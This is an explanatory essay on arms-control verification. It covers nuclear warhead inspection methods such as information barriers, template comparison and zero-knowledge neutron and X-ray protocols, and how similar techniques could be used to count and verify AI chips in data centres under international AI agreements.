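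The prototype counts about 262,000 gamma rays in two or three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the result with a template. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to make a fake. The computer clearly distinguished the two in 150 measurements of each. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, so a patient inspector could read it line by line.

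The experiment used ordinary laboratory sources, so it tested the computer more than its ability to recognise a warhead. The prototype needed two newly built circuit cards, which inspectors would also have to check. Because manufacturers still make the 6502, inspectors would need to confirm that a chip was old or matched the original. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chip with high-resolution X-rays.

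*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a laboratory test of analogue circuits, which were used partly because nobody can yet fully inspect the tiny features of a modern digital chip. Neither these circuits nor an old computer such as the Apple IIe would transfer easily to a data centre, where the measuring device might have to process far more data than an Apple IIe could handle. Some designs for AI inspections therefore try not to depend on a chip that both sides trust.

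### Torland and Luvania

Britain and Norway began their own research in 2007, the first time that a country with nuclear weapons and one without had worked together on this problem. They reversed their real roles for the exercise, with Norway playing the host, a fictional nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Britain playing the inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a preparatory visit in December 2008 and the mock dismantling of a bomb in June 2009, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

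The hosts took away phones and watches, made the inspectors pretend to change clothes, and issued numbered notepads, which they collected and read when the inspectors left. The inspectors swept the workshop for hidden radioactive material, then followed the "weapon" from one sealed container to the next over several days, and swept the workshop again at the end.

The two countries had jointly designed an information barrier to check the containers, and each had built a copy. The device ran on batteries and showed green if it detected enough cobalt and red if it did not. It erased its data straight after each result. The host could replace any module on request and give the old one to the inspectors to examine. Both copies worked, but the teams did not authenticate the equipment that the host supplied, and the inspectors' confidence would have depended on that step.

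In a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, the Norwegians played the inspectors, and the organisers had told the British hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no building plans and could not work out how someone might smuggle material out. The hosts would not explain how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would be reliable. They also worried that the hosts could fool the detector in a room they knew little about. A good information barrier was of little use to inspectors who did not understand the room or the container, and they left without a plan for a future inspection.

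The two countries then adapted their device to plutonium. In the autumn of 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of several hundred grams, with Euratom inspectors present. They improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection would be difficult.

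Larger groups have since taken up the work, including two that date from 2015 (Chambers 2020, *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*). One brought the United States and Sweden together with Britain and Norway. The other, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), has more than 25 member states. After talking through an imaginary dismantling step by step, the partnership's members concluded that information barriers and other available techniques should make multinational monitoring possible, though "tough challenges remain" (IPNDV, *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). This is an informed opinion, but talking through an inspection cannot show whether a particular machine can be trusted.

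Participants in the 2022 NuDiVe exercise rehearsed the dismantling of one mock warhead from the fictional state of Ipindovia. The organisers reported that this took thousands of working hours, including preparation. In 2023 researchers rehearsed the easier task of confirming that warheads were absent, at a former missile base in Switzerland. An honest host needs less protection for that measurement because the container holds no weapon to reveal.

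### Demonstrated but not used

The Los Alamos demonstration of 2000 was the strongest of these tests from the host's point of view, because the United States certified the system and used it on a real weapon component. Its builders also documented it as though Russia would authenticate it, but Russia never did. Russia certified the AVNG for use at Sarov, and the Americans saw much more of its design than inspectors normally would, although they had to watch it on video.

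Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had successfully demonstrated a viable system, meaning one that a host would allow near a secret item and that an inspector would trust. Many machines could tell plutonium from a decoy and indicate the result correctly with a light, but none had met both conditions.

No arms-control treaty appears to have used an information barrier of this kind on a warhead. Under the INF Treaty and New START, inspectors could see the neutron detectors' counts openly, because the governments had agreed that these measurements revealed too little to matter. No treaty in force has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead, so the fact that these barriers have not been used does not prove that they would fail.

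Luke thinks that research into "advanced information barriers" without a particular agreement in mind is a waste of resources, because designers need to know which measurement they are protecting and how much harm its loss would do. Kütt and Glaser would rather have a device ready before the next opportunity for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The AVNG's history partly supports their view. Its demonstration at Sarov came eight years after its specifications were published and seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended.

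## Comparing warheads without recording a secret

The AVNG passed a can of plutonium powder that had never been part of a bomb, because it checked only three properties that many objects share. A stricter test compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) reviews both kinds of system.

### The golden warhead

In the template method, the inspectors first choose a reference item, sometimes called the golden warhead. A machine measures it, usually by recording its gamma rays, and stores the result as a template. When the host later presents another warhead of the same model, the machine measures it and compares the result with the template. The governments do not have to agree on how much plutonium a warhead should contain, because the machine only detects differences.

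Comparing a warhead with a template can catch fakes that would pass a test of attributes. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) describe two kinds of fake in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. The host might replace a valuable material with a cheaper one in the same shape, for example by using plutonium from power reactors instead of weapons-grade plutonium. Or it might supply the right materials in a useless form, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely made shells. Slabs of weapons-grade plutonium would get three green lights from the AVNG but should not match a good template.

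American laboratories have built several template machines. In an earlier talk, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser report that one from Sandia National Laboratories reliably identified various weapons and components in tests at the Pantex weapons plant. Another, from Oak Ridge, distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind experiment.

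The method has two weaknesses. First, the template is secret because it is a detailed recording of a real warhead, and the machine cannot erase it after each measurement as the AVNG did. An inspector is not allowed to take it home, and if only the host holds it, the inspector can't be sure nobody has altered it. Second, someone has to show that the reference item is genuine, because if it is a dummy, every matching dummy will pass. According to Yan and Glaser, unresolved worries about the secrecy of templates were one reason researchers turned towards attributes in the 1990s.

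Researchers at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since found ways to compare two warheads without giving the inspector a readable recording of either. Their methods largely fix the first weakness but leave the second in place.

### Marbles and bubbles

The Princeton method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In such a proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

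*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob checks nine of the pairs to confirm that their buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If both buckets hold 731, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell whether that number was 40 or 90.

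Their first design for warheads likewise started each pair of detectors at the same random count. It needed a hypothetical detector that reset to zero whenever its count passed a fixed limit. Their *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposed a version in which the host chooses the starting count so that a genuine warhead brings it up to a total known to both sides.

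A suitable detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of liquid held above its boiling point. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Bubbles from a second exposure add to those from the first, so the tube records the combined total without any electronics.

The host shines a beam of fast neutrons through each warhead onto a grid of these tubes. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind them. Fresh tubes would record a picture of the warhead's interior.

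Suppose the two sides agree on a target of 1,000 bubbles in every tube, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in the way. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes that tube to neutrons until it contains 600, so the inspection brings the total to 1,000. Behind thicker metal, where the inspection adds only 100 bubbles, the host preloads the tube with 900. The inspector sees about 1,000 bubbles in every tube, so the image is uniform.

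If the host has replaced part of the warhead with something that lets through 500 neutrons at the first position, that tube ends up with 1,100. Even a genuine warhead will rarely give exactly 1,000, because neutron counts typically vary by about their square root, which is 32 here. An excess of 100 is about three times that and would happen by chance in roughly one tube in a thousand. One such reading in a grid of several hundred tubes would not prove much, so the inspector has to judge the whole pattern. A longer exposure also helps. Glaser (2015) showed simulated images with a target of 5,000, at which the same fake would give an excess of 500 against a typical variation of 71.

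*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how an inspection might proceed. The host makes a batch of tubes and measures the sensitivity of each. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to test. The host then prepares the preloads in private, using images of other warheads of the same model. It makes one set for each warhead, including the reference, at every angle and beam energy the inspector might ask for.

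At the inspection, the inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the corresponding sets. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind which warhead. Both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments and then count the bubbles. Afterwards, the inspector can have some of the tubes pressurised, which turns the bubbles back into droplets, and expose the tubes again to check that they work.

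### Keeping the secret out of the noise

Giving every tube the same average count does not protect the secret by itself, because the inspector could also study how much the counts vary. If the host could put exactly 600 bubbles into a tube every time, only the 400 or so added by the warhead would vary, typically by 20. In the tube behind the thicker metal, the warhead would add only about 100, and that number would typically vary by 10. An inspector who had seen a hundred matching warheads could measure the variation at each position, square it, and recover a rough version of the picture that the preloads were supposed to hide.

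The host avoids this by making the preloads with neutrons too, so that they vary in the same way. A preload averaging 600 bubbles then has a variance (the square of its typical variation) of 600. The variances of independent random counts add up, so when the beam adds an average of 400 bubbles, the total has a variance of 1,000. Behind the thicker metal, the preload averages 900 and the beam adds 100, which also gives a variance of 1,000. Every tube therefore has the same average and the same variation. The inspector learns nothing new from a match, because they could have produced equivalent data at home by pointing the beam at empty tubes with nothing in front of them.

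Random error in the host's own image of the warhead can undermine this. If the host happened to record 420 bubbles where the true average is 400, it would aim for preloads of 580, and the totals there would centre on 980 instead of 1,000. The typical size of these errors depends on the secret number, so over many inspections they could reveal something about it. Philippe and colleagues note that the host can make the errors as small as it likes by taking more images.

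### A host that prepares false preloads

Without the random choice, a host could easily pass the test with a fake. If the fake lets through 500, the host could preload that tube with 500 to bring the total to 1,000.

With one reference and one item to test, the host has to bring two sets without knowing which one the inspector will use with each. If it brings a true set and a false one, it has an even chance that the inspector will pair the true set with the reference and the false set with the fake. Otherwise the reference gives 900 and the fake gives 1,100. Over five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32.

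More items make it harder to hide a single fake. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) gives an example with 25 items and one reference. A host with one fake and one false set escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair them, so it would be caught 96 per cent of the time.

However, adding more fakes does not necessarily increase the host's risk of being caught. Suppose there are ten warheads and only the reference is real. The host brings nine false sets and one true one, and succeeds if the true set ends up behind the reference, which happens one time in ten. If the measurement also has a 10 per cent chance of missing a wrong pairing, the host escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. Philippe and colleagues think this may be enough to deter cheating. A 19 per cent chance seems rather high when the host could keep nine warheads,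 but a second round would cut it to under 4 per cent.

The host could also hedge by preloading every set with 550 at that position. The reference would then give 950 and the fake 1,050, and either could pass as random variation in one tube. Repeating the test would expose the trick, because the same small errors would recur.

A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secret. A wrong pairing leaves an image of the difference between the genuine warhead and the fake, and an inspector who learned what the fake was made of could deduce the secret from that image. The protocol protects the secret only if the host prepares honest preloads, which gives the host another reason to do so.

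### Cubes of steel and aluminium

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with a neutron generator on one side and a row of seven bubble tubes on the other. They tested a matching item and four fakes, with a target of about 1,200 bubbles per tube in total over ten exposures.

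The score below combines the seven tubes' deviations from the target, each relative to its expected error. A matching item should score about 7 on average.

| Item | Score | Chance that a matching item would score at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 6.6 | 47 per cent |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
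| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3 per cent |

The last fake shows why the two sides have to agree on a pass mark beforehand. If they rejected any result that a matching item would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, they would catch this fake, but one genuine warhead in 20 would also fail its first test. With a limit of 1 per cent, the fake would pass. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such small differences.

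The experiment is good evidence that the preloads work with real neutrons and real tubes. It is weaker evidence about warheads, since the team used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. The noise still depended somewhat on the reference item, because the team had set the preloads from only ten images of it.

### A secret foil

Fast neutrons reveal the amount of material in their path better than they reveal its isotopes. Vavrek and colleagues therefore argue that a well-chosen fake could pass the original Princeton test. The Princeton researchers suggest using neutrons of several energies, which different materials stop to different degrees. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp and colleagues, 2016) proposes an alternative that distinguishes isotopes directly.

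In this method, a beam of X-rays with a broad range of energies passes through the warhead. The nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at a few specific energies. For example, the more uranium-238 there is in the beam's path, the fewer X-rays remain at uranium-238's energies. The beam then hits a foil that the host has made from the same isotopes, in thicknesses that it keeps secret. The foil absorbs some of the remaining X-rays at these energies and re-emits them. Detectors shielded from the warhead record the re-emitted X-rays.

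The brightness at each energy depends on both the warhead and the foil. In a simplified example, a reading of 100 could mean that the warhead let through half of the X-rays to a foil that would have given 200 without the warhead, or a quarter to a foil that would have given 400. The inspector does not know which, but if the reference gives 100 and the next item gives 130 with the same foil, that item contains less of the isotope. The two sides can keep the foil in joint custody so that nobody changes it between measurements.

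MIT News' *Novel approach to nuclear arms control* reports that Kemp's team tested the idea on a computer model of a Soviet warhead, based on the 1989 Black Sea measurements. According to slides by Danagoulian, a team member, replacing the weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest signal by 107 times the expected error. Replacing it with a lower grade of plutonium, a swap that is much harder to detect, changed the signal by 14.6 times the expected error.

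Vavrek and colleagues then built the apparatus at MIT. Their substitute for a warhead was about three millimetres of depleted uranium between two sheets of plastic, which stood in for explosives. For the fake, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit of area, so weighing it would not have revealed the swap. They also tested a thicker version and a partial fake in which lead replaced half of the uranium. They concluded that the method could tell genuine objects from fakes with high confidence in a realistic time. They had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the figures for a real weapon still depend on extrapolation.

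The foil does not provide strictly zero knowledge, because the inspector sees a full spectrum. The inspector needs measurements from several angles to catch a fake with the wrong shape, but these also provide more data for working out the secret. In response, the host can use a different foil for each angle and add plates of warhead material to the warhead itself, in amounts unknown to the inspector. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that they are uncertain how much information would still leak. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, later reported an experiment with a related method that uses neutrons to detect both isotopes and shape.

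### What a small mistake gives away

A panel at Sandia examined the Princeton proposal and found several ways an honest host could accidentally reveal secrets. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the preloads are as sensitive as the warhead. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would find 600 bubbles in one tube and 900 in another, and would have a complete negative of the warhead's image.

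Smaller errors leak information more slowly. If the beam is 2 per cent too weak, the warhead adds 392 bubbles at the first position and 98 behind the thicker metal, so the totals are 992 and 998. The shortfalls from 1,000 are 8 and 2, which are in the same proportion as the secret numbers, 400 and 100. In one inspection, chance variation of about 32 hides a shortfall of 8. But if the same error recurred in a hundred inspections, the average would vary by only about 3, so the shortfall could be detected. Placing the warhead slightly off its mark has a similar effect, because its edges then show up as lines of high and low counts.

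Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing up the tubes before anyone counts them, so that the inspector can see that a count is wrong but not where it came from. The host could also look at the results first and hold back any that revealed too much. But the host could then hold back evidence of cheating too, which would undo much of the benefit of the inspector's random choice.

The panel also doubted that inspectors could repeat the test as freely as cryptographers repeat a zero-knowledge proof. A computer can run such a proof many times in seconds, while each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. Even one failure would cast suspicion on the host and expose part of the preload. Some hosts might also want to fail occasionally, and the panel gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who said he wanted his neighbours to believe that he had nuclear weapons.

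In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof persuades only the person who took part, since a record of it could have been faked. Marleau and colleagues observe that parties to a treaty want to convince other countries too, because those countries may suspect the parties of colluding.

### Where the reference comes from

Even a perfect comparison shows only that the items are alike. Marleau and colleagues wrote that everything the host has declared could match and still be equivalent to an empty container, and they saw no way to do without a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. Templates of computer activity have the same problem. Kimpson (2026) found in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that an operator who corrupts the reference recording can later hide training without setting off an alarm.

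The usual suggestion is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile. Vavrek and colleagues imagine inspectors arriving unannounced at a random launch site and choosing a warhead from a missile on active duty. To have a good chance of fooling them, a country would need to have put dummies on many of its missiles, which would weaken its own deterrent. New START inspectors already knew how to choose a missile and follow its front section to another building. But they never took a warhead away, and a host might object more strongly to inspectors taking a warhead than to their counting warheads.

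The inspectors would need a separate reference for each model of warhead, and could not get one this way for a model kept only in storage. The Princeton method also requires the reference to be present at every later comparison, so the two sides would have to keep a real warhead sealed and monitored, perhaps for years. The MIT method can use an earlier measurement of the reference, but then the foil has to stay unchanged.

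Yan and Glaser regard attribute tests as a useful complement to templates. A check for weapons-grade plutonium would at least rule out an empty container, but it would also require the sealed electronic box that the Princeton researchers were trying to avoid.

A reliable history of each warhead would help too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for tracking warheads, tested so far in simulation, in which a host proves that its records comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive details. It relies partly on commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix a record without revealing it. A host that had committed to its records years earlier would find it hard to fabricate a history for a dummy after inspectors asked for a reference. But the commitments would not expose a dummy that the host had listed as a real warhead in its first set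 of records.

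## Counting AI chips in a data centre

Inspectors of AI hardware already have to look out for dummy servers. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the accused allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while the inspectors were there.

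That inspection concerned export controls, but treaty inspectors would have much the same task, confirming that the chips on a list are in the building and that no others are. This is easier than checking warheads in one respect. Nvidia sells the H100 commercially, so inspectors can buy one and learn exactly what a genuine chip looks like.

### What inspectors would see, touch and record

Much of the research goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit focused mainly on what the chips were doing. Under his scheme, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. He also calculated how many inspectors this would take for a given amount of hardware and a given chance of catching a cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues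 call his scheme the main inspiration for much of their work, but note that the snapshot feature does not exist yet.

Inspectors can count chips without any new feature, and most later proposals include some form of count. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include inspections at data centres, seven include a register of where chips are, and five include tamper-proof cameras.

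Harack and colleagues expect an inspector in a data hall to see the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected, and very little else of value. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, inspectors would also confirm that every chip is an approved model, look for signs of tampering, check the site's security and read logs of what the chips have done. The logs would be useful only if the host could not alter them, and the paper mentions doctored logs as a way to cheat.

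Most of the proposals are vague about what inspectors may touch. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors confirm that a random sample of the declared chips is present. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that work says that inspectors could start counting chips, examining them for tampering and setting up cameras almost immediately with current technology. Avellar and Grunewald, with the Super Micro case in mind, want inspectors to handle the equipment to make sure it works.

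The proposals also differ in what they would do with the results. Scher and Thiergart would enter each chip's owner and location in a central register. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In the sensor layer, inspectors would check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site has done. None of the layers is simply a count, but a reliable count helps with this check because it limits how much computing the site could have done.

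A server at a known place could also check a chip's rough location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Nobody has to enter the hall. Avellar and Grunewald, who want to make smuggling more expensive, think governments could introduce the method in about a year. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years. They worry about a government that could extract a chip's secret key and use it to send replies from somewhere else.

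### A hundred thousand chips in five halls

Suppose a host declares 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. The servers stand in five halls, each with 625 racks of four servers. The inspection below is imaginary, but most of its steps come from these proposals and from older treaties.

Before the visit, the host provides a map of the racks, the serial numbers of the servers and chips, and the shipping records that show when they arrived. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the host also name everyone who will accompany the inspectors, so that nobody can pose as a lawyer's assistant. The inspectors need other records to compare with the host's list, but these are incomplete. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has running totals of chips shipped abroad, but these do not show which chips are in a building today.

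When the inspectors arrive, the host stops all movement of equipment into or out of the halls, as New START required at missile bases. The inspectors then compare the building with its plans. Harack and colleagues think established methods can show that a data centre matches its design and that its hardware and connections are as declared. Inspectors might measure the rooms to look for space that is unaccounted for, and follow the main power cables, cooling pipes and fibre lines to check that each ends somewhere on the plans. They need to do this because checking the listed servers will not reveal a room that is missing from the plans.

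The next step is to draw racks at random. The host must not be able to predict the draw, and may worry that the inspectors will steer it towards racks that interest them. To prevent both, each side can secretly write down a number from 1 to 3,125, the number of racks. They reveal the numbers together and add them, subtracting 3,125 if the sum is larger. The result is random if either side chose its number at random. The inspectors should draw positions from the map, including any shown as empty, and look at whatever is there. If they asked for serial numbers instead, the host could lead them to the listed servers and never to an unlisted one.

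At each chosen rack, the host's technician opens a server. The inspectors compare the serial numbers with the list, check for replaced stickers, and count the chips. They can also ask the technician to run a short calculation, agreed in advance, and time it. The host would first move its customers' work to another machine and disconnect the server from the network. A dummy would fail this test, and a server with missing or slower chips would take too long. An H100 can also prove its identity with the secret key it contains, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that these keys are safe from a determined government.

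The inspectors then seal the racks and install cameras at the doors. The IAEA's seals on nuclear material have individual numbers and show whether anyone has opened them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI inspections should likewise aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors, which they say could detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. A cautious host would want to test that claim, since heat and noise can show how hard a machine is working.

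Later visits can concentrate on the seals and on repairs. If 5 per cent of the servers needed opening each year, the host would break about 12 seals a week, so either an inspector would have to live nearby or the host's technicians would have to work in front of a camera.

Finally, the inspectors compare the count with the site's power supply and cooling. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 12,500 of them could draw 125 megawatts, not counting the cooling equipment. If the site could supply and cool 200 megawatts of servers, the host would have to explain the spare capacity, which might be for a planned expansion.

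A site's power draw gives only a rough estimate of how many chips it holds. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip, but 1.4 kilowatts may be closer once cooling is included. A site that draws 130 megawatts would hold 130,000 chips at the first figure and about 93,000 at the second. Inspectors could narrow the range by measuring the power draw of a few of the host's servers. They might then notice an undeclared hall of 20,000 chips, but probably not an extra thousand.

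### How many servers to open

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the host's records is false, for example because a listed server is missing or a dummy. A random check then finds a true record with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all find true records with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. As a rule of thumb, they need about 3/*f* checks for the same chance, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false.

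The formula does not depend on the size of the site, so 300 checks would work about as well at a site ten times as large. Inspectors need slightly fewer checks in practice because they do not check the same server twice, and the table allows for this. The table also shows how long the chips would take to perform 10²⁴ operations at the pace assumed earlier. The strictest draft treaty limits a training run to that number of operations.

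| False server records | Share of the site | Chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 10% | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 |
| 125 | 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 295 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 200 | 5 months | 1,410 |
| 2 | 0.016% | 16 | 5 years | 9,705 |

If a pair of inspectors takes 15 minutes per server, five pairs could check 295 servers in two working days, 1,410 in nine, and 9,705 in about 12 weeks. How much a 1 per cent error matters depends on the agreement. A host that had moved 1,000 chips to a secret site could complete a forbidden run there in a month under the strictest draft, but would need about 80 years under a limit of 10²⁷ operations.

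Sampling therefore does little to enforce the strict draft's other limit, of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have to check nearly every server once and then rely on seals and cameras. Harack and colleagues think that even one detailed inspection of a whole data centre might be a substantial task, and that frequent full inspections of the world's millions of AI chips would be infeasible. They would instead have inspectors return for repairs, challenges and random checks.

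The formula assumes that the inspectors draw each server separately. Drawing 75 racks and opening all four servers in each would be quicker and would also give 300 checks. But if the host had put its 125 false servers together in about 31 racks, the chance of finding one would fall to 53 per cent. Opening one server in each of 300 racks takes more walking but avoids this problem.

The figure of 300 checks also depends on inspectors recognising a dummy server when they see one. If they miss a dummy half the time, they need about 600 checks. In a case like Super Micro's, inspectors who checked only the stickers could miss every dummy, however many servers they looked at.

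Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. Technicians swap parts and mistype serial numbers. If half a per cent of an honest host's records were wrong, 300 checks would find at least one mistake 78 per cent of the time. A single mismatch would have been hard to explain under New START, but in a data centre it would be weak evidence of cheating. The parties would have to agree beforehand how many mismatches, and of what kind, justify a closer look, since a mistyped number on a working server is much less suspicious than an empty box.

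### Covers, screens and routes

Harack and colleagues say that somebody would still have to devise AI hardware equivalents of the shrouds and restricted access used under earlier treaties. The protective measures in the Chemical Weapons Convention are a reasonable starting point, and some of them suit a data hall better than a chemical plant.

Turning off screens is the easiest measure to adopt, because the servers can keep running. A monitor in a data hall may show customer names, job names and how busy each machine is, none of which inspectors need to count chips. The host can also remove papers such as network diagrams and customer lists, as long as it leaves the inventory.

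Covers are more awkward to use because a sheet over a rack, unlike New START's covers, hides the number of chips beneath it. That number might be 32 or, in one of Nvidia's newer rack-sized machines, 72. The sheet could also block the air that cools the servers. The host would do better to cover small things, such as customer names and the labels on network ports.

The agreement determines whether the host may also hide the cables. Inspectors who only have to count the chips at a site don't need to see them. If the agreement limits how many chips a host may connect in one cluster, the cables are part of the evidence of whether the host complies.

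A fixed route, like the one inspectors follow through a centrifuge hall, would suit a data hall because the racks stand in straight aisles. But the route must pass every rack that the inspectors might select for checking. If the host kept one aisle off the route, it could put all its false servers there.

Random selective access works better for chips than for chemicals. At a chemical site, inspectors who enter a quarter of the buildings have a 25 per cent chance of finding a violation confined to one building. In the data centre, 125 of the 12,500 servers are false, and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them by opening 2.4 per cent of all the servers. A large training run needs many servers, whereas one hidden reactor may be enough to make a chemical weapon. The method fails if all the extra chips are in a hidden room, because inspectors can select only racks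 that are on the map.

The chemical treaty's limit on sample analysis has no direct equivalent, since inspectors can count chips without taking samples. The closest equivalent would be taking a chip away for examination. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which would help show that the owners still have them. A chip's main memory loses its contents without power, so the host would mainly need to keep the server's storage drives. Admitting a single inspector, another of the treaty's measures, would protect little in a hall full of identical servers and would make the count much slower.

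The treaty's timetable would suit chip counts poorly because it gives a host up to five days before inspectors enter. In that time the host could take away 125 servers in a few lorries, or bring in 125 borrowed ones, though it could hardly empty a hall of 20,000 chips without anyone noticing. The treaty's ban on searching people and private cars is also a greater weakness here, because a single chip fits in a bag.

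### What the number gives away

An exact chip count reveals the host's total computing capacity, however well the host manages access. The inspectors also learn which generation of chip the host uses and how it arranges the racks. An engineer could guess at the network from these details. Repeated visits show how fast the site is growing and how often its chips fail. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, has more to lose than one that buys them from Nvidia.

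The approximate size of a large site is hard to keep secret because its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from outside. The chip generation is easier to hide. A site that draws 130 megawatts might contain H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips that do much more computation with the same power.

If the agreement only sets a maximum, inspectors can sometimes confirm that a site is below it without opening a rack. Suppose the limit is 200,000 H100-equivalents and the site has 1,000 racks. If no rack can hold more than 72 chips and no chip is more than 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site cannot exceed 180,000 H100-equivalents. The inspectors count the racks but do not learn how many chips they hold or what kind. To keep this information secret, the host has to stay well below the limit, and the inspectors have to be confident that it has not built a denser rack or a faster chip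 of its own.

A neutral inspectorate could count all the chips and tell the other governments only whether the site is below the limit. The inspectors would still know the number. Over several years, the date when the answer changed would also reveal something about how fast the host was expanding.

Coarse answers do not help find missing chips. To discover that 1,000 chips have gone to a secret site, somebody has to compare serial numbers from every declared site with the manufacturers' sales records. Without serial numbers, a host with two sites could also move the same servers from one to the other and have them counted twice, though seals or simultaneous visits would make this difficult. A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes a jointly run secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong. Such a secretariat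 could hold the exact figures and give governments only the coarse ones, but it would be an obvious target for spies.

### Halls closed to foreigners

A host may open most of its site but refuse to let foreigners into halls used for classified work. For sensitive facilities, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for their visits. But inspectors have little reason to trust a camera or seal that they cannot return to check.

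The host could instead bring the hardware out, as New START crews did when they took a missile's front section to another building. The inspectors would watch the doors and select a sample of positions from the hall's rack map. The host's staff would then remove the drives from the servers in those positions and wheel the servers out. The host could still substitute another server from inside the hall, but would have to fake its serial number. This method can find missing servers but not extra ones, so the inspectors would also need to check how much power and cooling the hall can receive.

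Harack and colleagues also discuss exempting a few sites at first and reducing the exemptions over time. They note that other countries might infer from the number and size of the exemptions how much of a host's computing is for military AI. The size of exemption the parties could tolerate depends on the limit they are enforcing. A closed hall with 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in six days, but would need almost 16 years to perform 10²⁷. If the limit were 10²⁷, the other side might reasonably leave the hall uninspected.

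A host that did not want to reveal the location of a secret site could still write down the site's location and contents and give the inspectors only a cryptographic commitment to that record. If the host later revealed the record, the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered it. Harack and colleagues warn that the original record might be a lie that nobody detects until much later, and suggest revealing some records at random or in response to a challenge.

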